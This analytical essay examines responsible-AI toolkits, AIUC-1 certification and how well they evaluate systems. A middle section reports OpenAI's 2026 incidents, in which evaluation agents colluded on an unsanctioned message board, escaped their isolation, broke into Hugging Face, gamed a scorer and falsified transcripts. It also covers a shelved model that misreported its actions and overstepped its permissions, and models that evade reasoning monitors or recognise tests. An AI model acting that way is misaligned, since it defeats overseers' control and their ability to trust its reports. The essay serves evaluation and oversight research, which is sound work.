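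The tests would improve the retailer's record considerably. A competent tester would try hiding instructions in an application, and would check whether the assistant could send emails or open files that it shouldn't. AIUC-1 is weaker on unfair rankings. It includes bias among the harmful outputs to test for, but the benchmark it suggests is ToxiGen, the collection of hateful and harmless statements that Hartmann and colleagues used. An assistant could do very well on ToxiGen and still reject far more women than men, and AIUC-1 does not require selection rates by group. If the retailer thought to add unfair ranking to its own list of risks, the quarterly tests would have to cover it.

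AIUC describes some of the stronger safeguards as optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting users pause, stop or redirect the system. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so the assistant could email rejections without anyone confirming them. The published requirements also set no maximum failure rate for the tests. AIUC may apply one when it decides whether to issue a certificate, but a buyer can't tell from the requirements how many successful attacks are too many.

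The two "society" requirements concern severe harm from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main evidence for meeting them is test results from the developer of the underlying model. This is understandable, since a retailer can't run a bioweapons evaluation, but it means the certificate relies mainly on the developer's own findings about the most dangerous capabilities. AIUC argues elsewhere in the submission that an assessment of the underlying model can't establish whether a company has properly controlled the agent it built from that model.

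### Who tests, and who pays

AIUC runs the technical tests itself, and accredited outside auditors assess the controls. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British standards body BSI, one of those auditors, describes its part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The audit is annual and the tests are quarterly.

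AIUC's team also looks for gaps and works with the company to fix them before it runs the tests, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop the standard. The assessment typically takes four to eight weeks in all. Fixing problems before a test is good for safety, but a tester who helped with the fixes may be less inclined to find fault with them.

The security executive Lenny Zeltser examines these incentives in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. A company seeking certification chooses its auditor, the agent it submits, and the tools and data the assessment covers. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings, where agencies take payment from the companies they rate, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial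 crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt their insurance business. The argument is reasonable, and credit rating agencies had no equivalent incentive. The strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears, since a firm that only earned commission on policies would have less to lose. It also applies only to harms that lead to claims. A customer who loses $50,000 because of an agent's mistake will probably demand compensation, but an applicant whom the hiring assistant unfairly rejects may never find out.

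AIUC discloses its commercial interest, says certification doesn't guarantee safety, and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC-1 too, because if AIUC's tests miss a kind of failure, they could miss it in every certified agent.

The certificate is gaining acceptance anyway. KPMG has announced that it is the first Big Four accounting firm with a certified AI capability. In October the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which governs the widely used SOC 2 security audit, partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partnership could add some of the outside authority that Zeltser found lacking.

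### The comparison with ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers an organisation's management system for AI, which is how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and improves its processes. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. Auditors first review the documents and the management system's design, then check whether the system operates effectively. The certificate lasts three years, with surveillance audits every year.

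In the second stage, the auditor checks more than paperwork and might ask for proof that the retailer held its risk reviews. But the audit examines the retailer's management, so the auditor doesn't have to attack the hiring assistant or measure how often it makes mistakes. The retailer could follow its process faithfully, underestimate the risk of hidden instructions and still keep its certificate.

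ISO/IEC 42001 has better safeguards for certifiers' independence. National bodies such as UKAS in Britain accredit the certifiers, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for them, according to BSI. AIUC-1 produces better evidence about a particular agent. Zeltser suggests that buyers look for both, which seems sensible if they also ask for the latest quarterly test results and check that the certificate covers the agent they are buying.

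### What records are good for

A company can't test an AI system it doesn't know it has. If a store manager has been using a free chatbot to sort job applications, even the best attack test won't help until someone finds out. An inventory makes discovery more likely, and platforms such as Credo AI's also offer to search for unregistered AI, though the advertised "100% AI Visibility" may be hard to achieve.

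Records also make someone responsible. AIUC-1 requires a named person to approve each important change, and written plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and costly hallucinations. A manager who has to sign the statement that recruiters check every rejection may find out whether they do. A customer can also configure a governance platform to require test results as evidence, which helps to get the testing done.

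Logs matter most after something has gone wrong. Suppose the retailer discovers the hidden instructions in March. If it has logged the assistant's inputs and outputs, as AIUC-1 requires, it can search for other applications containing the same trick and reconsider the people who lost out. Credo AI's audit trail would show who approved the assistant and on what evidence. However, AIUC-1 makes it optional to log an agent's full chain of actions or to make the logs tamper-evident, and an investigator who suspects the company itself would want both.

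These are good reasons to keep records, but they don't establish that certification or governance platforms reduce incidents. AIUC's submission gives no incident rates for certified and uncertified agents, and Gartner's survey on governance platforms didn't measure harm. AIUC may be well placed to supply better evidence, because an insurer learns about losses. It has recommended that financial institutions classify incidents and near misses in a common way, including which control prevented or limited the loss. Claims data in that form would let outsiders compare certified agents with similar uncertified ones. Careful companies are presumably more likely to seek certification, so following the same agents before and after certification would be even more informative.

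## OpenAI in 2026: failures found by investigation and alignment testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's computers. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had done badly in tests of alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. Most of the numbers that responsible-AI toolkits compute would probably have been the same with or without these failures.

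### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to attack a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI used fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do.

The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they communicated with one another, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They later gained control of a research computing cluster at OpenAI. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

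Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, then investigated the agents' behaviour with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

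### What the investigators looked for

Many of the July transcripts ran to millions of tokens, whereas a harmful chatbot answer usually fits on one screen. A single transcript could still be misleading, because much of the work took place between agents. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test to run risky experiments for the group. Someone who read only one agent's transcript might have seen a request for help and missed the project it belonged to.

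The investigation also covered what agents did when they couldn't complete a task within the rules. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before July. OpenAI found that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents seldom gave up, and many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one.

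To study motives, the investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the program that would score them, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help their peers (an agent could have several motives). About 60 were mainly interested in the scorer. OpenAI's account places more emphasis on agents looking for solutions. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions better wouldn't stop an agent that wants to fool the scorer. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, so the numbers are rough.

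The agents misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. They had already worked out the hidden answers by cheating, but believed the scorer would check their method. It didn't, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks. A manager who saw only the scores might then have concluded that the models were excellent at the exercise.

### What the investigation needed

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They couldn't draw confident conclusions after the first visit, and after the second they were very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. Most of the published analysis uses a larger set of transcripts that OpenAI supplied for the third visit.

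By then they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Three people couldn't read all that in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol search it, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had assembled the data.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover and could redact any non-public information. The investigators took no payment and reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that an investigation that also covered root causes could take weeks or months.

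### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two ways: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

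Suppose an office worker asks an agent to draft a reply to a supplier. The agent exceeds its task by sending the reply and accepting a higher price, then lies by telling the worker that the draft is ready for review.

Alignment tests check for this sort of behavior. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes several methods, including static evaluations for known risks, simulations of deployment, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, which stress-tests a model's alignment.

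In response to the results, OpenAI cancelled the GPT-6.1 release and, after the July incident, paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, it has added an alignment evaluation that can block a model before its own staff use it. IBM's Model Risk Evaluation Engine, by contrast, has no automatic block.

### Would the toolkit metrics have changed?

The table is the author's analysis, based on what each metric computes. It doesn't report tests of the products.

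| Metric | Break-in at Hugging Face | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness gaps | No, because there were no decisions about groups of people to compare | No |
| Feature attributions | No, because they explain single predictions | No |
| Drift and traffic | Possibly, if someone monitored the agents' activity and investigated the cause of a jump | Possibly, if someone compared its tool use with its predecessor's |
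| Text-harm scores | Very unlikely, because technical messages needn't be violent or hateful | Very unlikely, because a false report can be polite |
| Control records | Only if a reviewer checked which agents the monitoring covered | Only if approval required a passed alignment test |
| Prohibited-action checks | Yes in principle, if they covered outside systems and runs lasting days | Probably for exceeding the task. For deception, only if they compared the agent's reports with its actions |

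Some evidence supports the traffic entry. On 4 July, before the break-in, heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal OpenAI service. Staff opened a security investigation, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. The leaders of that response didn't know that agents had been communicating with one another, although another team had noticed this in late May. Staff saw the warning sign but treated it as a narrower security problem than it was. People could easily make the same mistake with a drift alert from a commercial monitor.

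Before July, OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. An employee asked on a questionnaire whether the company monitored its agents could honestly have answered yes, so a control record might have been reassuring and mostly true despite the gap. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

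Prohibited-action checks come closest to measuring the right thing, but they depend heavily on which actions are on the list. During the attack, one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and asked whether the other agents objected. An agent that had helped break into Hugging Face vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). If the list had prohibited only unsolicited emails, both agents would have passed. Microsoft's prohibited-actions evaluator would have had another problem because it covers only single-turn exchanges.

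### Whether the comparison is fair

A vendor could reasonably object that customers don't buy fairness libraries to catch hundreds of colluding agents. Most customers deploy models they didn't train and face more ordinary harms. A bank whose loan model wrongly rejects applicants will learn more from error rates than from a search for secret message boards. It also can't spend $400,000 on computing to read transcripts, and it usually can't see a rented model's unedited reasoning.

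Testing by developers is also efficient, because if OpenAI finds that a model lies about its actions and fixes it, every customer benefits. OpenAI proposes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they each control, which is a sensible principle.

Customers may also face much less risk than the July test suggests. OpenAI later built an evaluation of how readily a model working on ExploitGym compromises computer infrastructure. Using the instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. But a company that builds its own agent writes its own instructions and often its own software, so it can't assume the same reduction.

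The objection is largely right about who should run the most demanding tests, but it is a much weaker defence of a company that shows its board a dashboard of toolkit metrics and calls its agents safe. That company is relying on the developer's tests, so its board should see those results too.

### When developers miss something

This division of work leaves customers dependent on what developers notice and disclose. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to Xinhua, the state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, customers could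 have learned of at most about a third of the incidents from OpenAI's disclosures.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The two sides also differ on how OpenAI discovered the incident. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI said in August that its own security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and it then notified Hugging Face.

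No customer's toolkit could have prevented this, since the main model was never on sale. Hugging Face had no opportunity to test it either.

Outside evaluators can reduce the dependence on developers. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models on site, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The arrangement is promising, though OpenAI still controls access.

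Some failures will also appear only after customers connect a model to their own tools and data, as an airline might to build a refund agent. Neither OpenAI nor an outside evaluator can test every such deployment.

### Tests a customer can run

The events of 2026 suggest several tests that need only a copy of the customer's agent, made-up data and a log of the agent's actions. One such customer is the airline that requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500.

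Its staff could ask the agent for an $800 refund when no manager is available. The agent should stop and explain the problem. Staff should vary the request and its wording, and count how often the agent splits the refund into two smaller payments or finds another way around the limit. If it never does either in 200 independent trials, they can rule out a failure rate above about 1.5% at 95% confidence for requests like those tested, using the same calculation as for Foundry's defect rates.

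They could then compare what the agent tells the passenger with the log. The agent fails if it reports a refund it never made. This comparison often needs no LLM judge, because the log records whether the payment was made.

A third test would plant a message from another agent saying that the refund has been approved. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" on the message board. OpenAI concluded that its agents weren't careful enough about whom they worked with. The airline's agent should accept approvals only from the system that managers use.

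The airline should run some of these tests over hours, with more tools available than the task requires. It should keep the log where the agent can't change it, since Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents they studied had falsified parts of their own transcripts. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes models, because GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but less honest.

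A small team could probably do a useful version of this in a few days. AIUC-1's quarterly tests for unauthorised tool calls check some of the same things, so a customer buying a certified agent could ask for those results first.

### Limits of deeper evaluation

The July investigators had far better evidence than any toolkit provides, and they still warn readers about their conclusions. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and it made errors that they didn't notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the agents' point of view. Since the same model had taken part in the attack, they couldn't rule out that it misled them on purpose. They couldn't question the main model. The falsified records they found were small and obvious, but the investigators might have missed subtler ones.

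Another weakness of alignment tests is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate will be 0.2 × 5% = 1%, a fifth of the rate in real use. More tests of the same kind would only make the 1% estimate more precise. OpenAI discusses this "eval-awareness" together with external validity, the question of whether test results hold outside the test.

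Agents can also behave worse when they recognise a test. The July agents knew they were in an evaluation, and many kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer. The failure rate in a test may therefore overstate the danger in ordinary use as well as understate it.

Monitoring models during real work avoids some of this, but it depends on models revealing what they are doing. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, but better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Under adversarial conditions, it could sometimes evade monitors. If a company sees fewer alerts after switching to such a model, the model may be behaving better, or the monitor may be missing more misbehavior.

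## How organisations use the tools, and whether they displace deeper evaluation

A weak toolkit does little harm if a company also tests its systems thoroughly. Critics worry more that a company will test less because it has the toolkit.

"Safety theater" adapts "security theater", a term that the security expert Bruce Schneier popularised in *Beyond Fear* (2003) for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Schneier later conceded that some theater is worthwhile, such as the electronic bracelets that hospitals put on newborn babies to prevent abductions. Abductions are so rare that the bracelets can't prevent many. They do calm parents whose fear is out of proportion to the danger, but reassurance does harm when people already worry too little.

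Displacement is a stronger charge than theater, because it concerns what an organisation does and not only how its staff feel. The argument has three premises:

1. The toolkit reassures people more than its evidence warrants.
2. Reassured people ask for less of the evaluation that would find serious problems.
3. The organisation would otherwise have done that evaluation.

The evidence gets thinner down the list.

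### Questionable measures in official tools

In a 2023 review for the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, Kaye and Dixon examined how far questionable metrics have spread into tools that governments and international bodies publish or promote. They sampled 18 tools used in Australia, Canada, Dubai, Ghana, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*. The review covers questionnaires and written guidance as well as software, so it provides little direct evidence about commercial products.

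Kaye and Dixon report that "more than 38%" of the 18 tools, which must mean seven, mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures they consider problematic. The three are SHAP, LIME and the four-fifths rule when it is applied outside American hiring.

The bar for inclusion is low, so a guide that merely mentions SHAP counts the same as software that automatically applies the four-fifths rule to loans. SHAP is also a reasonable debugging aid, so recommending it isn't always a mistake. The coverage left out these distinctions. VentureBeat ran *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, and IAPP wrote that more than a third of the tools had "critical flaws". Kaye also spoke of "faulty AI fixes" in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, but added that the review had found a lot of thoughtful work. The finding is good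 evidence that these measures are common in official tools, but weaker evidence that seven of the tools are bad.

Kaye and Dixon also found such measures in at least 12 items in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. That may be a small share, since the catalogue is among the largest of its kind. But a buyer could easily take a listing by an intergovernmental body as a sign of quality. Kaye and Dixon want the hosts of catalogues to screen the tools they list.

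Singapore's government publishes AI Verify, software for testing AI systems. Kaye told Hendrix that AI Verify at some point incorporated IBM's disparate impact remover. An idea from a 1978 American guideline on hiring thus passed through a computer science paper and an IBM library into Singapore's testing tool. At each step, people could reasonably have assumed that somebody earlier had checked whether it was suitable.

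Nobody seems to have repeated the count since 2023, so it's hard to know whether official tools have improved. The World Privacy Forum has since observed people using some of them, as it describes in *How AI Governance Tools Put Policy into Practice in Canada and Chile*. Kaye (2025) compares tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore in *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*. Kaye still wants publishers to assess tools before releasing them, but concludes that some shortcomings may appear only when people use a tool in context. If so, a catalogue host that checks each tool only once, before listing it, will miss some problems. AWS was recommending the SHAP library to its customers in 2026, so at least one of the three measures is still in circulation.

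### Safety scores that rise with capability

Safety scores can also give false reassurance when they rise because models have become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Then they checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of models matched the capability ranking. The match was close for some benchmarks, including ones for truthfulness and knowledge of ethics, but much looser for others, such as tests of social bias.

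Suppose a developer trains a larger model and its truthfulness score rises from 60% to 75%. The developer can announce progress on safety even if nobody there did any safety work, because larger models tend to score better anyway. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Inside an AI company, it could displace work on problems that greater capability doesn't solve, since managers who get credit for safety this way have less reason to fund that work.

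A benchmark that mostly reflects capability can still be useful, because a model that knows more may make fewer false statements, which is good for users whatever the cause. But a model can become more capable without becoming more honest. Such a benchmark could have shown an improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra, the capable but less honest model that OpenAI shelved.

### Who takes the results at face value

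Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 machine-learning practitioners for *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023). The participants thought aloud as they worked through a realistic task, in which they investigated for a hospital whether a model could predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Twenty already had experience with Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. The other ten had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness, so they did the task without a toolkit, took a tutorial on one of the two toolkits, and then did a similar task about predicting patients' use of medical services.

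Twelve of the 30 participants took the toolkits at face value. They ran every available metric without considering what it meant, or declared a model satisfactory once some metric, often an arbitrary one, reached a certain value. This was true of six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine people with moderate experience and two of the eleven with the most. One participant said, "if the toolkit correctly implements techniques, I have faith in it". But correct code guarantees only that the arithmetic is right. The hospital would still have to decide whether equal selection rates are a sensible goal when one group of patients is sicker than another.

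The groups were small, and the more experienced people may have been more sceptical to begin with. Participants were also unpaid volunteers who mostly wanted to learn about harms from algorithms, and the researchers recruited some of them through the toolkits' own chat channels. Ordinary developers with a deadline might be even less critical than these volunteers.

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, a think-aloud study by Deng and colleagues, one participant felt uncomfortable because they couldn't see what the toolkit was doing to the data, then felt more at ease as soon as they saw Fairlearn's dashboard. The dashboard may well have been informative, but the participant hadn't yet used it to check anything. This finding and the experiments in which data scientists misread SHAP charts make it fairly clear that toolkits over-reassure a sizeable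 minority of the people who operate them. These studies don't cover the board members, compliance officers and regulators who receive the results, and who usually know less about the metrics.

### Do reassured people stop looking?

The before-and-after comparison by Balayn and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. Before the tutorial, the ten newcomers didn't naturally think about algorithmic fairness. Afterwards they discussed how their model's outputs might be unfair, weighed fairness metrics against one another and against accuracy, and considered ways to reduce the unfairness. One said that seeing the toolkit made them realise "there's bias everywhere".

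The researchers also asked about concerns that fairness metrics don't cover, such as invasions of privacy, the environmental impact of computing, and whether anyone should build the model at all. They saw no sign that the toolkits changed how much attention people paid to these. This is some evidence against displacement, because a toolkit that narrowed people's thinking should have made them pay less attention to some of these concerns.

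This is weak evidence, though. Even if a toolkit caused one person in five to drop a concern, there would be an 11% chance (0.8^10) that none of ten people would do so. The participants had also just spent about an hour answering questions about harm, which might have offset any narrowing of their concerns. One credited the discussion more than the toolkit for changing their views.

More experienced participants thought narrowing was a danger, and 55% of them raised concerns about the toolkits. One said that fairness is "just a small checkbox" for many companies. These participants have seen more companies than the researchers have, so their opinions deserve some weight, but they were mostly describing what they feared others would do.

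Deng and colleagues observed a subtler effect when they asked 11 practitioners, all new to fairness toolkits, to build a model that would help Portuguese schools decide which pupils needed extra tutoring. Seven initially planned to predict a number, such as a pupil's grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category after discovering that the toolkits supported categories better.

Converting predicted grades into categories can hide a serious mistake. Suppose pupils get grades from 0 to 20, and anyone below 10 counts as needing help. If the model predicts a 9 for a girl who will actually get a 2, a fairness metric based on categories will record no error, because both grades are below 10. But a school that gives the most tutoring to pupils with the lowest predicted grades would give her far too little. If the model makes this mistake mostly with poor children, the toolkit won't show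 the disparity.

In that sense, participants replaced a harder question with one they could answer with the toolkit. Most also copied code straight from the tutorials, and only one tried to reason through what the choice of metric or sensitive group would imply. Seven participants dealt with sensitive information such as sex by deleting or ignoring it, and none of them considered whether other inputs might stand in for it. Nothing suggests that the toolkit caused this last mistake, which they could have made without one. The time limit may explain some of the haste, but 14 of the 24 people who answered a related survey question said they would also look for the fastest available solution at work.

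### What toolkits leave to the user

Toolkit design may encourage this narrowness. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, analysed 27 toolkits for AI ethics, 16 of them from technology companies. Most treated ethics as technical work for individual data scientists or engineers. Many included advice to consult the people a system would affect, but little guidance on how to find those people or what to do if they objected. For its Community Jury, for instance, Microsoft recommends "a neutral user researcher" but offers little help on what neutrality would involve.

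Suppose an analyst finds that the tutoring model underserves poor children. The toolkit might offer another metric or an algorithm that adjusts the predictions. But if the problem is that the school system has bought too little tutoring, or that the launch is in a week and the manager won't delay it, the toolkit doesn't help. Participants interviewed by Balayn and colleagues described similar situations. They often said they could make a harm visible, but that whoever had requested the model made the final decision on deploying it.

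Other reviews reach similar conclusions. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who audit AI and surveyed 435 tools. They found that many tools help to set standards and evaluate systems but often fall short in supporting accountability. In *The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits*, Hollanek (2024) argues that most toolkits rest on a reductionist idea of ethics, which limits how much change they can bring about. These critiques are plausible, but Wong and colleagues and Hollanek studied mainly what toolkits contain, so they can't show that users would have investigated further without the toolkits.

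*Harmful Impacts of ML* (2025), a newer interview study, reports questionable practices and no common standard in how 30 developers think about harm. Its sample seems very similar to Balayn and colleagues' 30 participants, so it may not be independent evidence.

The closest thing to a documented case of premature reassurance is OpenAI's response to the outage that preceded the Hugging Face break-in, when staff seem to have stopped searching too early because of a partial fix. But no toolkit was involved, and the staff were responding to a security problem, so the case shows only that premature reassurance can realistically happen.

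### Why there is so little evidence

Researchers have mostly studied whether people can use the tools. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools, ten of them software toolkits. Most of the evaluations were small usability studies in which individuals tried a tool in a laboratory or an online notebook. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, meaning whether using a tool causes the change it is meant to cause. At least three of those four were about guides for running workshops, so there is even less evidence on software.

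The distinction matters because usability can work against effectiveness. A company might find that its data scientists can run a fairness check in five minutes and understand the chart, but still not know whether they ever delay a launch because of the result. Berman and colleagues also cite a warning that people may trust a tool too much because it is easy to use. Many designers try to fit their tools into existing ways of working, even though responsible AI is often needed because those ways of working aren't good enough.

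Commercial products are mostly absent from this research. Berman and colleagues excluded two tools because they required a commercial licence, and Kuehnert and colleagues left out tools available only on special request. If a company pays for a governance platform, outside researchers have probably never evaluated it, though the vendor may have private results.

Berman and colleagues studied only public documents, so they could have missed good internal evaluations. But a vendor with strong evidence that its product prevents harm would have a commercial reason to publish it.

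### What organisations would have done otherwise

A toolkit can displace deeper evaluation only if the organisation would otherwise have done it. In the survey by Deng and colleagues, only five of 31 respondents said their organisation had a defined process for fairness. Fifteen said it didn't, and 11 weren't sure. Eleven said their organisation would provide enough time and resources to deal with a fairness problem, and ten said it wouldn't. The researchers advertised the survey partly in online communities interested in fairness, so a typical company in 2022 probably did even less.

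Balayn and colleagues also report that organisations often set no requirements related to harm, and that several participants investigated harms or organised training as volunteers. Without a free fairness library, a company like that would probably do no fairness testing at all. So the library isn't displacing deeper evaluation there, though it may be weak and its users may trust it too much.

Displacement is more plausible in a company that already has money for testing. Suppose a bank has $500,000 a year for checking its AI systems and spends $200,000 of it on a governance platform. That leaves $300,000 for people who attack its chatbot or look for errors in its loan model. But the compliance department might pay for the platform instead. The platform might also save enough staff time on paperwork to cover its cost, or require test results that the bank had never asked for.

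There is no good evidence on which of these is usual. No published study seems to compare an organisation's testing budget, number of testers or hours of testing before and after it bought a toolkit. The savings on regulatory expenses that Gartner projects don't settle the question, because they could come from less duplicated paperwork or from less testing. Accepting or rejecting the third premise of the displacement argument is therefore close to a guess.

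Evidence that toolkits lead to deeper investigation is also sparse. One of Balayn and colleagues' participants imagined running a quick check, finding something unexpected and deciding to explore it, which is how a toolkit ought to work. Others used the results to explain fairness to colleagues in business roles. That could matter a lot, because in Deng and colleagues' survey, 22 of the 24 people who answered the question said stakeholder demand influenced whether they tested for fairness. A chart showing a large fairness gap might persuade a manager to pay for an investigation. But the studies don't trace a bad result to an investigation and a repaired system.

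A good result could have the opposite effect on the same manager. If toolkits displace deeper evaluation, they probably do so mostly after good results, and researchers who study only reactions to bad results would miss this.

Governments can also use a tool to create demand for testing. Kaye told Hendrix that Chile's public procurement agency changed its bidding process for AI so that public bodies tell vendors how to measure fairness and explainability. A vendor that had never tested its product might have to start. New York's Local Law 144 similarly made some employers commission audits. In both cases, the value of the extra testing depends on the measures officials choose, and a badly chosen measure would produce more paperwork without finding more problems.

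### Developers that supply the tests

Companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google had developed or distributed some of the tools and techniques in the World Privacy Forum's sample. VentureBeat points out that these companies also build many of the AI systems that the tools measure, which Kaye compares to developers "grading their own homework". In their commercial products, IBM and Microsoft likewise supply both language models and the software that grades applications built on them.

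There are good reasons to involve these companies. They know how their systems work, they can afford to build software and give it away, and a small company may have no other source of free tests. Kaye and Dixon recommend identifying and preventing conflicts of interest, but they don't propose excluding the companies. Kaye also wants strong external evaluation alongside whatever developers provide.

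The conflict is less serious for metrics that are easy to check. Anyone can recalculate an impact ratio from the decisions, so a vendor would gain little by fudging it. An LLM judge is much harder to check, because the vendor controls the model, its instructions and the default threshold. Perhaps the vendor's most important choice is which tests to include. A company that sells chatbots has little commercial reason to build a test that makes most chatbots look dangerous, and customers won't notice that it's missing.

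None of this proves that vendors' tools are lenient. Researchers could test this by having people label several thousand answers from IBM's, Microsoft's and other companies' models, then checking whether each vendor's judge is more lenient towards that vendor's models than towards competitors'. Until someone does, a buyer can at least follow Chile's example and choose the measures before talking to vendors.

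Researchers have conflicts of interest too. All three researchers on Berman's team worked in industry research, and one on Wong's team was at Microsoft Research. Both teams still published unflattering findings, so an industry salary doesn't automatically discredit a study.

### How to tell displacement from weakness

A weak toolkit and a toolkit that displaces other evaluation can look identical from outside, because in both cases the dashboard shows no problem while a serious one goes unnoticed. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how much other evaluation the organisation would have done without the toolkit.

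Berman and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from education research, where the effect of a new curriculum raises much the same difficulty. One option is to compare companies that adopt a toolkit with similar companies that don't, before and after. Suppose both groups start with 40 days of in-depth testing a year, and the companies without the toolkit increase this to 44 because regulators have become stricter. The results for the adopters would then mean different things:

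| Adopters' days of in-depth testing | Estimated effect | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| From 40 to 44 | 0 days | No displacement, even if the toolkit is useless |
| From 40 to 34 | −10 days | Displacement |
| From 40 to 52 | +8 days | The toolkit prompts more testing |

Companies choose whether to adopt a toolkit, so comparing adopters with non-adopters would work only if testing in both groups would have changed in similar ways without it. A company that buys a toolkit because it has just had a scandal would probably have increased its testing anyway.

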